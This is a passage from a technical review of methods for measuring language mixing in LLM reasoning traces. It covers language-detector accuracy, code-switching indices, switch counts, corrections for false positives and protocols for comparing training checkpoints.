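In the main table of the paper's current version, two pairs of language shares add up to more than 100%. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, the Chinese and English shares are 94.1% and 8.3%, which give the 102.4% mentioned earlier. The same model's Thai and English shares are 84.1% and 16.6%, which add up to 100.7%. Subtracting the published changes gives the shares before training, and for Llama on Chinese these also exceed 100%, at 104.3%. Counting mixed words towards both languages could produce such totals, but the paper describes a separate class for mixed words, which does not support that explanation.

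Some target-language shares also differ between the main table and an appendix table that covers only Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. Each total below is one of these shares plus the English share from the main table.

| Model and test | Target share, main table | Target share, appendix | Totals with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Korean MATH500, after training | 88.0% | 80.3% | 98.1% and 90.4% |
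| OLMo-2-1B, Ukrainian MATH500, after training | 0.1% | 29.8% | 72.8% and 102.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Ukrainian GSM8K, before training | 82.9% | 97.9% | 98.9% and 113.9% |

The main table appears more reliable because two of the three appendix figures are incompatible with the English shares, and the paper's comparison of easier and harder training data repeats the 88.0% for Qwen. These comparisons only check consistency, and confirming the figures would require the original traces.

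These errors are too small to account for the largest changes. Llama ended at 0.3% Ukrainian, whether it began at 82.9% or 97.9%. Smaller differences are less reliable. In a comparison of ways to keep Llama reasoning in Ukrainian, the two highest target-language shares are 88.0% and 85.0%, but the 88.0% and its corresponding English share of 13.0% add up to 101.0%. A reliable ranking of those methods would require recalculating both shares from the traces with one script.

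## Identifying the language of each segment and checking the detector

Script detection cannot find English in a French trace, but a language classifier can, because it also uses spelling and vocabulary. However, the classifier needs a stretch of text to work on, and its errors can outnumber the real off-language passages when those are rare.

### How a language classifier works

Most classifiers rely on character n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive characters. The three-character n-grams in "thing" are "thi", "hin" and "ing", and "ing" is much more common in English than in French. A classifier learns from labelled text how strongly each n-gram indicates each language.

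The Python library langdetect combines this evidence by multiplication. For a text with the n-grams g₁ to gₙ, the probability of language L is proportional to

P(L) × P(g₁ | L) × … × P(gₙ | L)

Here P(g | L) is the frequency of the n-gram g in language L. The library scales the results so that they add up to 1. It also draws n-grams at random, so a borderline text can get different labels in different runs unless the user fixes the random seed.

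fastText, from Facebook AI Research, adds up learned vectors instead. As *OpenLID-v3* (2026) explains, it represents a text by the sum of the vectors for its words and character n-grams. From that sum it calculates a score s for each language and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(L | text) = exp(s_L) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

fastText is fast and works well in many languages, which has made it the usual choice for sorting large collections of web text.

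Many programs keep only the most probable language. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set of difficult cases, compares fastText with three other classifiers, and all four return exactly one label per input. A line that is half Chinese and half English therefore gets a single language label, as does a line that contains only "x = 3".

### Short and mathematical text

A single n-gram is weak evidence of a passage's language. If each n-gram in a French passage were typically 1.5 times as probable in French as in English, and the n-grams were independent, five of them would favour French by about 8 to 1 and twenty by more than 3,000 to 1. Neighbouring n-grams overlap, so the evidence grows more slowly than this, but longer text is still much easier to label.

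Mathematical vocabulary makes short text even harder to identify. The French "équation" and the English "equation" share five of their six character trigrams. The line "Solution : x = 3" could be in either language, and removing the formula leaves only the word "Solution", which is spelled the same in both.

*What Language is This?* (2026) tests fastText on two collections after training it on a third. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.85 on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but only 0.16 on Tatoeba, a collection of mostly short example sentences. The collections differ in more than length, but the result suggests that accuracy on formal prose may not carry over to brief notes in a reasoning trace.

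Classifiers do not solve the problem of romanised text either. The scores in *CHALIS* for transliterated and irregularly spelled text include several zeros.

### Choosing the segment

A segment is a stretch of text that gets one language label. Longer segments give the classifier more evidence, but they can hide short passages in another language. The table below uses the earlier Greek trace of 3,000 letters, which contained an English passage of about 60 words and had a Greek share of 90.7%.

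| Segment | Likely result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | Greek | The English passage is too short to change the label |
| Line | English if the passage has its own line, otherwise uncertain | A line can be a two-word heading or a long paragraph |
| Sentence | About five English sentences | Formulas and abbreviations confuse sentence splitting |
| Overlapping windows of 100 characters | Four or five wholly English windows if they advance by 50 characters | Windows at each end contain both languages |

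*Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang et al., 2025) labels whole traces. It runs langdetect on the trace and on the answer, and counts a response as consistent only if the question's language is the only one detected in each. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was tested on MMATH, a set of 374 mathematics problems in ten languages. The model's responses were consistent on 0.7% of the Japanese problems, 10.9% of the French, 63.0% of the Chinese and 91.0% of the English.

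These differences are too large for detector errors alone to explain, but a trace written entirely in English gets the same score as one with a single detected passage of English. Some of the 9% of English responses that failed may have contained another language, while langdetect may have misidentified others because of their formulas. Reading a sample of the failures would distinguish the two cases.

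Sliding windows can locate a passage in another language without relying on line breaks. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) applies fastText to overlapping 100-character windows in each reasoning step and keeps predictions with confidence above 0.6, so a step can be labeled with several languages. The threshold probably removes many windows that contain formulas or a change of language, so the share of discarded windows belongs in the results.

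Small segments also give the detector more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 2% of windows, and the errors are independent, a step with ten windows has an 18% chance of at least one false label. A window with a fixed number of characters covers different amounts of content in different languages. At the word lengths in the constructed Chinese–English trace, 100 characters hold about 60 Chinese words but about 18 English ones.

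### Line-level and word-level pass rates

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, which is the source of much current practice. It has about 7,100 prompts and covers 15 languages. Some prompts should be answered in the language they are written in, while others are in English and include an instruction to answer in another language.

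For the line-level test, the researchers split each response at its line breaks and label the lines with fastText. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is

LPR = responses with every line in the right language / all responses

The word-level pass rate (WPR) covers only the responses that pass the line-level test:

WPR = responses that pass both tests / responses that pass the line-level test

Ordinary classifiers do not label single words, so Marchisio and colleagues use rules. In six languages with non-Latin scripts, including Arabic, Korean and Chinese, they search for English words from a dictionary, leaving out capitalised entries, which are often names or acronyms. In languages with Latin script, they look for non-Latin characters, so they miss an English word in a French sentence.

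The different denominators can make the word-level result look far too good. Meta's Llama 2 70B Instruct had an average LPR of 48.3% on prompts that should be answered in the language they were written in, but a WPR of 97.9% on the languages with non-Latin scripts. In Arabic its LPR was 0.3%, or about one response in 300, so its Arabic WPR was based on very few responses. In Korean no response passed the line-level test, so the WPR was zero divided by zero. The benchmark therefore also reports the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is 2% when the LPR is 1% and the WPR is 100%.

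These tests need changes before they can be used on reasoning traces. Marchisio and colleagues removed prompts that called for code or equations, and they limited responses to 100 tokens. They also ran fastText only on text longer than four words because it was less precise on shorter text. In the Korean lemon tree solution, that rule would skip the English headings "Initial Investment" and "Time to Break Even".

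Length is an even larger problem. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of lines and the errors are independent, a response of n lines, all in the right language, passes with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 95% for five lines and 37% for a hundred. A model that writes longer traces could therefore have a much lower LPR even if it never changed language.

Later work has added averages, which record how much of a response is in the wrong language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports the share of lines in the right language alongside the LPR. The original benchmark gave that share only in an appendix. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) averages the mismatch over tokens, lines and whole responses, using Unicode for tokens and fastText for lines and responses. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) proposes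 an entropy measure as an alternative to pass/fail results.

A reported WPR can't be interpreted without its formula, because papers use the name for different quantities. The original WPR counts responses, but *TLPO* (2026) defines WPR as the share of words whose characters all belong to the target language's character set. *TLPO* describes this as consistent with earlier definitions. If a model writes 100 Korean responses of 200 words each, and every response contains one ordinary English word, the original WPR is 0%, while the WPR in *TLPO* is 99.5%. *TLPO* also reports a response pass rate, which would be 0% here.

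### The sentence-level test of Greek traces

Kirouane and Petrocheilos labelled sentences by hand to find "islands" of another language, which measuring the share of Greek in a whole trace can miss. Their test covered about 150 traces per condition. The base Qwen model changed language 16.4 times per 100 sentences, and OpenAI's base model did so 9.7 times. None of the fine-tuned models changed language in the test.

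The contrast is large, but the zeros do not rule out occasional islands. If none of 150 randomly chosen traces contains one, up to about 2% of all traces still could, at 95% confidence. One person labelled the traces, without written guidelines or a second annotator to measure agreement. It is unclear whether every published count came from the hand labels, because the paper describes rescoring the base models' traces with a "current scorer" and mentions an earlier value of 19.0 for Qwen.

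The hand labels and the Greek share also measure different things. About 2% of the fine-tuned Qwen model's traces had a Greek share below 0.9, so a random sample of 150 should include about three of them. A trace with a share this low can still have no switches if it is entirely in English, or if its Latin letters come from terms inside Greek sentences.

### Combining methods and allowing uncertain labels

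Zhu and Wang's October 2026 protocol combines script detection with a classifier, a search for language changes and manual review. Its program removes formulas, code, identifiers and the standard answer before classifying the text. They plan to calibrate the program separately for each written variety, such as Tanzanian Swahili or Chinese in simplified characters, because error rates in one language may not apply to another.

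Allowing the labels "mixed" and "unknown" also makes the uncertainty easy to report. If 92% of segments are in the target language, 3% are in another and 5% are unknown, the target-language fraction is between 92% and 97%, assuming the known labels are correct. Dropping the unknown segments gives a single figure of 96.8%, which is right only if those segments have the same mixture of languages as the rest.

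Zhu and Wang will assign models to reason in particular languages and will group each trace by its assigned language, whatever language the detector finds. Detector errors can therefore distort the measured compliance rate, but they cannot change the accuracy comparison by moving traces between groups. Zhu and Wang also plan to repeat the compliance measurement with other classifiers and with corrections from the manual review.

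### Validating a detector on hand-labelled segments

A detector's reputation doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on a particular set of languages. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) compares three detectors on 200 texts that a Somali speaker labelled, 40 each in English, Somali, Arabic, French and Swahili.

| Detector | Accuracy, all five languages | F1, Somali | 95% interval for Somali F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
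| fastText | 60.0% | 0.140 | 0.000–0.286 |
| GlotLID v3 | 74.0% | 0.829 | 0.712–0.919 |
| langdetect | 79.5% | 0.884 | 0.796–0.945 |

The oldest detector, langdetect, had the highest scores, although its interval overlaps with GlotLID's. fastText identified only three of the 40 Somali texts as Somali. At that rate, it would report a target-language fraction of about 7.5% for a model that reasoned entirely in Somali.

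Published false-positive rates can also mislead. *What Language is This?* reports a rate of 0.0027% for fastText on a test covering about 1,940 languages. For each language, the rate is the share of texts in all other languages that wrongly receive its label. If the languages are about equally common, these errors add up to about 5% of all texts across all the labels. A study of language mixing instead needs the share of target-language segments that the detector labels as something else.

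The best test material is the traces under study. A validation can proceed as follows.

1. Split and clean the traces with the same program as in the main analysis, then draw segments at random from each language and from early and late checkpoints.
2. Write rules for names, technical terms, headings and segments with two languages.
3. Have two people who read both languages label the segments without seeing the detector's output. Report how often they agree, and settle the disagreements.
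4. Calculate the sensitivity, which is the share of off-language segments that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of target-language segments that it flags. Give an interval for each.
5. If the results lead to a new confidence threshold, measure the error rates again on fresh segments.

The rules for names can change the results considerably. *CS-YODAS* (2026), a collection of speech that mixes languages, reports that a large part of the detector's apparent misses were segments whose only foreign words were names, because the annotators and the filter had treated names differently.

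A random sample may contain too few off-language segments to measure sensitivity well. If 1% of segments are off-language, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten. Finding nine of those ten gives a sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to almost 100%. Researchers can add test cases by translating some target-language segments into English. Real off-language text is often shorter and more mixed than these translations, so the measured sensitivity is likely to be too high.

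### Correcting the rate when off-language text is rare

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when few segments are off-language. If 10 of 1,000 segments are off-language, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% would be expected to flag 9 of them correctly and about 20 of the other 990 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
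| Off-language | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Target language | 19.8 | 970.2 | 990 |
| Total | 28.8 | 971.2 | 1,000 |

The detector flags about 29 segments, but only nine of them are off-language. The measured off-language rate is therefore 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%.

Let π be the true off-language rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The apparent rate a includes the off-language segments that the detector finds and the target-language segments that it wrongly flags:

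a = πs + (1 − π)f

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (a − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1%.

When off-language text is rare, the correction depends heavily on the false-positive rate, f. If f were 1%, the formula would give 2.1%. If f were 3%, it would give about −0.1%, which is impossible. Ten false positives in a validation sample of 500 target-language segments are consistent with both rates, since the 95% interval is roughly 1% to 4%. The formula is therefore more useful when off-language text is common or the validation sample is very large.

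When off-language segments are rare, reading every flagged segment is usually better. In the example, a person would read 29 segments and find nine that are off-language. This gives a minimum rate of 0.9% without an estimate of f, and dividing by the sensitivity gives 1%. Reading the segments removes the false positives, but the 1% still depends on an uncertain estimate of sensitivity.

*CS-YODAS* shows how often automatic detection can be wrong. Annotators checked 700 segments that an automatic pipeline had proposed as mixed-language speech and confirmed only 18%. After the researchers used this feedback to revise the pipeline, 70% of 120 proposed segments were correct. Misses can matter as much as false alarms. Among 100 Arabic segments, the detector flagged 29 as mixed, while the annotators found 36. The detector had missed 20 of those 36 and wrongly flagged 13 others.

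Some reasoning models produce off-language text even more rarely than in the example. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports unwanted Chinese characters at rates of 0.38% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS and 0.12% for Qwen3-30B. If 0.12% of segments were off-language, only 5% of the segments the example detector flagged would be off-language. Searching for Chinese characters works much better if the target language does not use them.

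The measured rate can also be too low. With the same detector, a true rate of 50% would be measured as 46%. If training reduced the true rate from 50% to 1%, the measured rate would fall only from 46% to 2.9%, which understates the improvement.

### Language models as labellers

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model can follow instructions to ignore equations, treat "Cauchy" as a name or return "mixed". It can also use the surrounding sentences to label a short phrase. Marchisio and colleagues decided against using language models to label single words because an earlier study had found F1 scores of 79 to 86 out of 100 when language models detected word-level changes of language. That study dates from 2023, so its scores are a poor guide to current models.

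New F1 scores would not resolve this either, because F1 depends on how common off-language text is in the test set. The detector in the worked example has an F1 of 0.94 when half the segments are off-language and 0.46 when 1% are, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. Researchers should therefore validate a language model as they would any other detector, on segments from the traces under study.

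The test set should also include cases that might mislead a language model in particular, such as an English sentence about Greek grammar, which the model might label as Greek, or a trace that contains an instruction, which the model might follow instead of labelling. Researchers should keep the model version and prompt fixed, and run some segments twice to see whether the labels change. A person should read the segments where the language model and an ordinary classifier disagree, and also check a sample of those where they agree, because both can make the same mistake.

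Formatting errors can be mistaken for findings about language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a language model to judge whether 58 Greek responses from the fine-tuned OpenAI model were grammatical, and it accepted only 23. A bug had left a stray formatting marker at the start of otherwise correct answers, and the judge treated it as a grammatical error. Once the bug was fixed, the judge accepted 40. It had accepted 32 of 57 responses from the base model, so the fix turned an apparent loss of grammatical ability into a gain.

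## Counting switches and describing how languages are mixed

The target-language fraction measures how much of a trace is not in the target language, but not how that text is arranged. Suppose two traces of 1,000 words are both 90% Korean. One has a single English passage of 100 words, and the other has fifty two-word English phrases spread throughout. A Korean reader who doesn't know English would miss a whole section of the first argument but might follow most of the second.

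The two cases differ in their number of switches, the points where the language of the counted text changes. The first trace has two, one into the English passage and one out of it, and the second has 100. But a trace written entirely in English has none, so a switch count can't replace the fraction.

### Four statistics for a set of traces

Li and colleagues record a switch at the first token of the new language, ignoring formulas. For each model and prompt language, they report four statistics:

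- the share of problems with at least one switch;
- the average number of switches per problem, in both directions;
- the average number of tokens between consecutive switches;
- the fraction of tokens in a language other than the prompt's.

The third statistic does not appear to match its definition. For QwQ-32B-Preview on English problems, the published value is about 150,000 tokens between switches, yet the model's longest response had 32,768 tokens. The value is probably total tokens divided by total switches. If so, it measures how rare switches are, and a large value doesn't mean that the model wrote long passages in each language.

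Unlike the fraction, a switch count barely depends on the unit. The constructed Chinese–English trace has four switches whether we count characters or words. But the switch count is much more sensitive to detector errors. If a detector mislabels ten isolated words in a 1,000-word Korean trace, the Korean share falls only to 99%, but the trace appears to have 20 switches. Missing a short insertion lowers the count. Without "Wait", the constructed trace would have two switches instead of four, while its Chinese share would rise only from 74% to 78%.

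### Indices from linguistics

Linguists call the alternation of languages code-switching or code-mixing, and they measured it long before reasoning models existed. Das and Gambäck (2014), in *Identifying Languages at the Word Level in Code-Mixed Indian Social Media Text*, introduced the Code-Mixing Index (CMI) for Facebook messages that combined English with Bengali or Hindi:

CMI = 100 × (1 − max(wᵢ) / (n − u))

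Here wᵢ is the number of words in language i, n is the number of tokens, and u is the number of language-independent tokens, such as names and abbreviations. The index is the percentage of words outside the most common language.

The M-index, or Multilingual Index, measures how evenly a text is divided between languages. It comes from a coding manual that Barnett and colleagues published in 2000 for researchers who study bilingual speech. If pⱼ is the share of words in language j and k is the number of languages,

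M = (1 − Σpⱼ²) / ((k − 1) Σpⱼ²)

The result is 0 for a text in one language and 1 for a text divided equally.

Neither index takes account of where the languages change. For that purpose, Guzman, Serigos and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Tools for Exploring Variation in Code-Switching for Linguists*, proposed the I-index, or Integration Index. It is the share of neighbouring word pairs in which the two words are in different languages:

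I = number of switches / (n − 1)

In this formula, n counts only words with a language label. The constructed trace has 14 Chinese words, 5 English words and 4 switches. Its CMI is 100 × (1 − 14/19) = 26.3, its M-index is 0.63, and its I-index is 4/18 = 0.22.

The table below applies the indices to the two Korean traces and to two others of the same length.

| Trace of 1,000 words | Korean share | Switches | CMI | M-index | I-index |
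|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean with one English passage of 100 words | 90% | 2 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| Korean with fifty English phrases of two words | 90% | 100 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.100 |
| English with one Korean passage of 100 words | 10% | 2 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| English throughout | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three indices takes the target language into account. The first and third traces therefore get identical scores, although one is almost entirely in the right language and the other almost entirely in the wrong one. The last trace gets the same zeros as a trace entirely in Korean. Linguists had no reason to avoid this, because a bilingual conversation has no target language.

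When a trace has two languages and the target is the more common one, the CMI is simply the off-language percentage. It can't exceed 50 with two languages, and *Complexity Metric for Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2017) objects that it gives this maximum even to a sentence with a single switch. Gambäck and Das (2016), in *Comparing the Level of Code-Switching in Corpora*, revised the index to include switches. Srivastava and Singh (2021), in *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text*, give the revised formula as

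CMI_new = a × CMI_old + b × P/n

where P is the number of switches and the weights a and b add up to 1. In this form, the first term can approach 100 while the second stays below 1. With equal weights, the first two Korean traces score 5.001 and 5.05, so the switches have almost no effect. If P/n is also a percentage, the scores are 5.1 and 10. A published value is therefore hard to interpret without the weights and the scale.

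The M-index depends on k, the number of languages in the text. If one of the 100 English words in the first trace were Japanese instead, k would be three and the M-index would fall from 0.22 to 0.11, although the Korean share would be unchanged. Researchers should therefore fix k in advance for all the traces they compare.

The I-index can distinguish texts that have nearly the same M-index. Guzman and colleagues compared two books that mix Spanish and English, *Killer Crónicas* and *Yo-Yo Boing!*. The books' M-indices were 0.96 and 0.95, but their I-indices were 0.197 and 0.034, which means that the first changes language about every five words and the second about every 29.

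To summarise its line labels, *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* uses entropy, which also ignores order. The researchers average the shares of the languages over all the traces in a dataset and calculate

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

from the averaged shares. If half the traces were entirely French and half entirely English, H would be at its maximum for two languages even though no trace mixed them. A low value is ambiguous too. DeepSeek-R1's entropy on Japanese logic puzzles was 0.01, which means that nearly all the lines were in one language, but not necessarily in Japanese. Calculating the entropy of each trace before averaging would remove the first problem but not the second.

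### Clustering, meaning and single words

Two traces can have the same fraction and the same number of switches and still look very different. The fifty English phrases could be spread evenly through the Korean trace or concentrated in one paragraph. To describe the timing of switches, Guzmán, Ricard and colleagues (2017), in *Metrics for Modeling Code-Switching Across Corpora*, adapted a measure called burstiness. It uses the lengths of the spans, the uninterrupted stretches in one language. If m is their mean and σ their standard deviation,

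burstiness = (σ − m) / (σ + m)

If the phrases are evenly spread, the burstiness is about −0.12. If only two Korean words separate each phrase from the next, and the rest of the Korean comes before the first phrase and after the last, the burstiness is about 0.70. The I-index is 0.100 in both cases. However, burstiness needs many spans to be meaningful, and most mixed traces probably have too few.

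None of these measures shows whether a mixed text makes sense. Srivastava and Singh took a Hindi–English sentence, "FATHER ab hospital mein hi rahenge" ("Father will stay in the hospital now"), and swapped "FATHER" and "hospital". The sentence no longer made sense, but its CMI, M-index, I-index and burstiness stayed the same. They also asked three bilingual people to rate how mixed ten sentences were, from 0 to 10. One sentence with a CMI of 0 received ratings of 0, 1 and 9. Ten sentences are too few to establish how often people disagree.

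Counting switches requires a rule for single foreign words. Pattichis, LaCasse and Torres Cacoullos (2026), in *Re-evaluating the Word Token for Bilingual Speech Processing*, analysed ten recordings of Spanish–English speech and separated single-word insertions, such as "flashlight" in a Spanish sentence, from switches of several words. In one recording, including single words raised the number of switches from 228 to 357. The increase varied between recordings, so including single words also changed their ranking. The count for a reasoning trace with many isolated foreign technical terms would be affected in the same way.

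Pattichis and colleagues also warn against the usual practice of rounding the I-index to two decimal places. When rounded this way, five of their ten recordings had the same value, 0.02. Reasoning traces need even more precision, because switches per token would round to 0.00 for every model in the comparison below. Switches per 1,000 tokens or words is therefore a more convenient unit.

### The comparison on Chinese mathematics problems

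Li and colleagues tested models from two families, Qwen and DeepSeek, on the Chinese version of MATH500. Qwen2.5-32B was only pretrained, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences. QwQ-32B-Preview and the later QwQ-32B are reasoning models from the same developer. The chat model DeepSeek-V3 is the comparison for R1-Zero and R1. The switches per 1,000 tokens in the table are calculated from the published number of tokens per switch.

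| Model | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Switches per 1,000 tokens | Off-language tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.50 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.61 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 1.71 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.82% |
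| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 1.45 | 0.38% |

QwQ-32B-Preview had the highest value on every measure. It switched languages on more than three-quarters of the problems, but less than 5% of its tokens were off-language. Most of its responses were Chinese with a small amount of English, so the first figure alone might overstate the mixing and the second might understate it.

Raw switch counts can hide differences between models whose responses differ in length. QwQ-32B made only 14% fewer switches per problem than QwQ-32B-Preview, but its responses were more than twice as long, averaging about 3,420 tokens compared with 1,580 when Li and colleagues cut responses off at 4,096. It made 63% fewer switches per 1,000 tokens, and its off-language fraction was 89% lower. Li and colleagues also found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched slightly more often per token in longer responses, and that harder problems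 had longer responses. Models should therefore be compared on the same questions as well as per token.

Li and colleagues conclude that models trained with RLVR mix languages most, followed by pretrained models, and that supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences suppress mixing. The results for QwQ-32B-Preview support this on every measure, but for the other RLVR models, whether RLVR increased mixing depends on the measure. QwQ-32B switched languages on twice as many problems as the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, but its off-language fraction was only a third as large. R1-Zero had fewer switches per problem than DeepSeek-V3 but ten times the off-language fraction.

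### Why R1-Zero and R1 change places

The largest reversal is between R1-Zero and R1. R1 made about 21 times as many switches per problem, but R1-Zero had about twice the off-language fraction.

Dividing the published averages suggests how this could happen. Among responses with at least one switch, R1-Zero averaged about 1.9 switches and R1 about 16. If each off-language passage begins and ends with a switch, R1-Zero had about one passage per affected response and R1 had about eight. Based on the average response lengths, R1-Zero's passage would be about 140 tokens long and each of R1's about four. On this reading, R1-Zero occasionally wrote a paragraph in English, while R1 inserted many short English phrases.

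Another explanation also fits the figures. A Chinese problem answered entirely in English adds to the off-language fraction without adding any switches. If R1-Zero had answered four of 500 problems this way, those responses alone would account for a fraction of about 0.8%. Li and colleagues' program recorded the starting language of each response, which would help to distinguish the two explanations, but their table does not include it.

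The conflict that Li and colleagues note with DeepSeek's account is weaker than it first appears, because DeepSeek's language reward counts words, not switches, and R1 did have the smaller off-language share. A trace with many short insertions can earn a higher reward than one with a single long English passage. However, both shares are below 1%, and a few responses could reverse their order.

Li and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they used greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) while DeepSeek sampled. This is plausible but untested. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of switching to English at each of 1,000 points in a trace. Greedy decoding would produce no switches, while random sampling would produce at least one in about 63% of traces. So R1-Zero could mix languages often in DeepSeek's samples and rarely in Li and colleagues' test. But sampling might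 also increase R1's mixing, so the explanation works only if sampling increases R1-Zero's mixing more. Testing this would require sampling several responses to each question from both models at the same temperature and measuring mixing with the same detector.

On the English version of the problems, R1-Zero and R1 never switched languages, and QwQ-32B-Preview switched on 0.6% of them. An evaluation in English alone would therefore have found almost no mixing in any of the three models. Averaging the two languages would also be misleading, because QwQ-32B-Preview's rates of 77.4% in Chinese and 0.6% in English would become 39%, which is far from both. The zeros cover only switches into Chinese, since the detector could not have recognised a third language.

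### Four switching patterns

Li and colleagues read QwQ-32B-Preview's responses and identified four patterns of switching. The most common was switching for a single phrase, which they attribute to precision or efficiency. The others were switching for English technical terms, switching for fixed phrases from a reasoning or answer format, and changing language completely when the model had difficulty. The numbers below assume that each example occurs once in a long trace.

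| Pattern | Example | Switches | Off-language words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single phrase | "the ratio of 相似 triangles", with the Chinese for "similar" | 2 | 1 |
| Technical term | 我记得有一个 Pythagorean identity ("I remember there is a Pythagorean identity") | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning or answer format | A Chinese solution that ends with the heading "Final Answer" | 1 | 2 |
| Complete change | 或者, perhaps the problem is to show that CD = 4, followed by more English (或者 means "or") | 1, if the model does not change back | Possibly hundreds |

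Switch counts and the I-index detect the first two patterns well, but the off-language fraction hardly changes. No count can tell the two patterns apart, because both are short insertions in the middle of a sentence. The boundary is unclear even to a reader, since Li and colleagues classify "undefined" as a phrase chosen for precision, although it is also a technical term. They don't report how many switches belong to each pattern or whether a second person agreed with the classification.

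Format phrases affect the share of problems with a switch the most. If a model ended every Chinese response with "Final Answer" and wrote no other English, 100% of those responses would contain a switch, but only 0.2% of the words in a 1,000-word response would be English. Such headings may account for some of QwQ-32B-Preview's 77.4%. Recording the position of each switch would identify these switches, because they would cluster at the end of the trace.

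A complete change, by contrast, adds only one switch, or two if the model returns to the first language, but it can make up most of the off-language text. It therefore shows up in both the off-language fraction and the length of the longest off-language span. Li and colleagues report that this pattern usually appears on harder problems and that the model often fails to solve them even after switching. They suggest that the model may be trying to "clear its mind". The pattern is evidence only that English follows signs of difficulty, which would also happen if long, unsuccessful traces had more opportunities to drift into English.

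### A minimum set of statistics

Researchers can describe the amount and arrangement of mixing with six figures, reported separately for each prompt language:

- the target-language fraction;
- the share of traces entirely in another language;
- the share of traces with at least one switch;
- the number of switches per 1,000 counted words;
- the median and maximum length of off-language spans;
- the share of those spans that are a single word.

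The CMI and M-index add little to this set, and the I-index is almost the same as the fourth figure. Counts of switches in each direction aren't useful on their own either, because the directions alternate in a two-language trace, so the two counts differ by at most one. The languages at the start and end of the trace are more informative.

The definition of a switch, the detector and the decoding settings should accompany the figures. Pattichis and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, citing two publications that analysed the same collection of bilingual speech but reported code-switching in 5.8% and 9.2% of the utterances.

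## Comparing checkpoints during training

The statistics in the previous section describe a model at a single point in training. To find out whether training causes language mixing, researchers have to measure the model repeatedly as it trains. A change between checkpoints is informative only if the questions, sampling settings and detector stay the same.

### A checkpoint protocol

A series of measurements can proceed as follows.

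1. Set aside questions that the model never sees in training, and translate them so that every language has the same set. Include some hard questions and some from outside the training domain.
2. Fix the prompt wording, the temperature and the token limit for the whole series.
3. Sample several responses to each question from every checkpoint, beginning with the model before training, and save the full text.
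4. Run one version of the detector on all the saved traces. If the detector changes, rescore every checkpoint.
5. For each response, record the language statistics, the length, whether the answer was correct, whether it was in the required format, and whether the response reached the token limit.
6. Repeat the training run with different random seeds.

Several samples per question reveal switches that happen only occasionally, but they are not independent of one another. If m is the number of samples per question, N the total number of responses and ρ the correlation between responses to the same question, the sample is worth about

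N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent responses. With eight samples for each of eight questions and a correlation of 0.5, 64 responses are worth about 14. Extra questions therefore usually add more information than extra samples.

The starting model should be evaluated again alongside each later batch, because the software can change unnoticed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos re-evaluated their starting model after reinforcement learning and found that 1.1% of responses lacked the requested answer line, compared with 24% before. A default setting had switched off the reasoning trace. Once they corrected it, the starting model reproduced all 5,156 of its earlier responses exactly.

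Measuring accuracy also requires a scorer that works in every language tested. In Greek, 17,500 is written as 17.500, which the scorer in the same study interpreted as 17.5. Of the six answers in this form, it marked five correct ones wrong. This changed the published accuracy by less than half a point, but a reward program with the same fault would give higher rewards to answers in English notation, which might itself encourage the model to change language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fixed the fault before using the scorer for reinforcement learning.

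### Training rollouts and held-out questions

During training, the model produces responses called rollouts, which the algorithm scores and uses to update the model. Their language is easy to record because the text already exists. However, the questions differ from step to step, so the share of English can rise just because a batch is harder. Rollouts also use the training sampling settings, which may differ from those users will have.

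Selecting the successful rollouts adds another bias. If a share s of rollouts is in English, and English rollouts succeed with probability p and the others with probability q, the English share of the successful ones is

sp / (sp + (1 − s)q)

A model that writes half its rollouts in English and half in the target language, with success rates of 60% and 40% respectively, would appear to write 60% of its rollouts in English if only successful ones were counted.

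*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* uses rollouts to plot language against training step, but its tables use held-out questions. The caption of the main curve refers to "rewarding" rollouts, which may mean the curve includes only rollouts that earned a reward. The curves are useful for finding when a change happened, but the held-out results are better evidence of how large it was.

The measured amount of language mixing also depends on the held-out questions. After training on Korean problems that included harder ones, Qwen-2.5-1.5B wrote 14.5% of its words in Korean on GSM8K, 2.1% on the harder MATH500 and 23.4% on Global MMLU-Lite, a test of general knowledge. The drift therefore extended beyond mathematics, but it varied too much across tests for a single percentage to describe the checkpoint.

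### Drift in translated word problems

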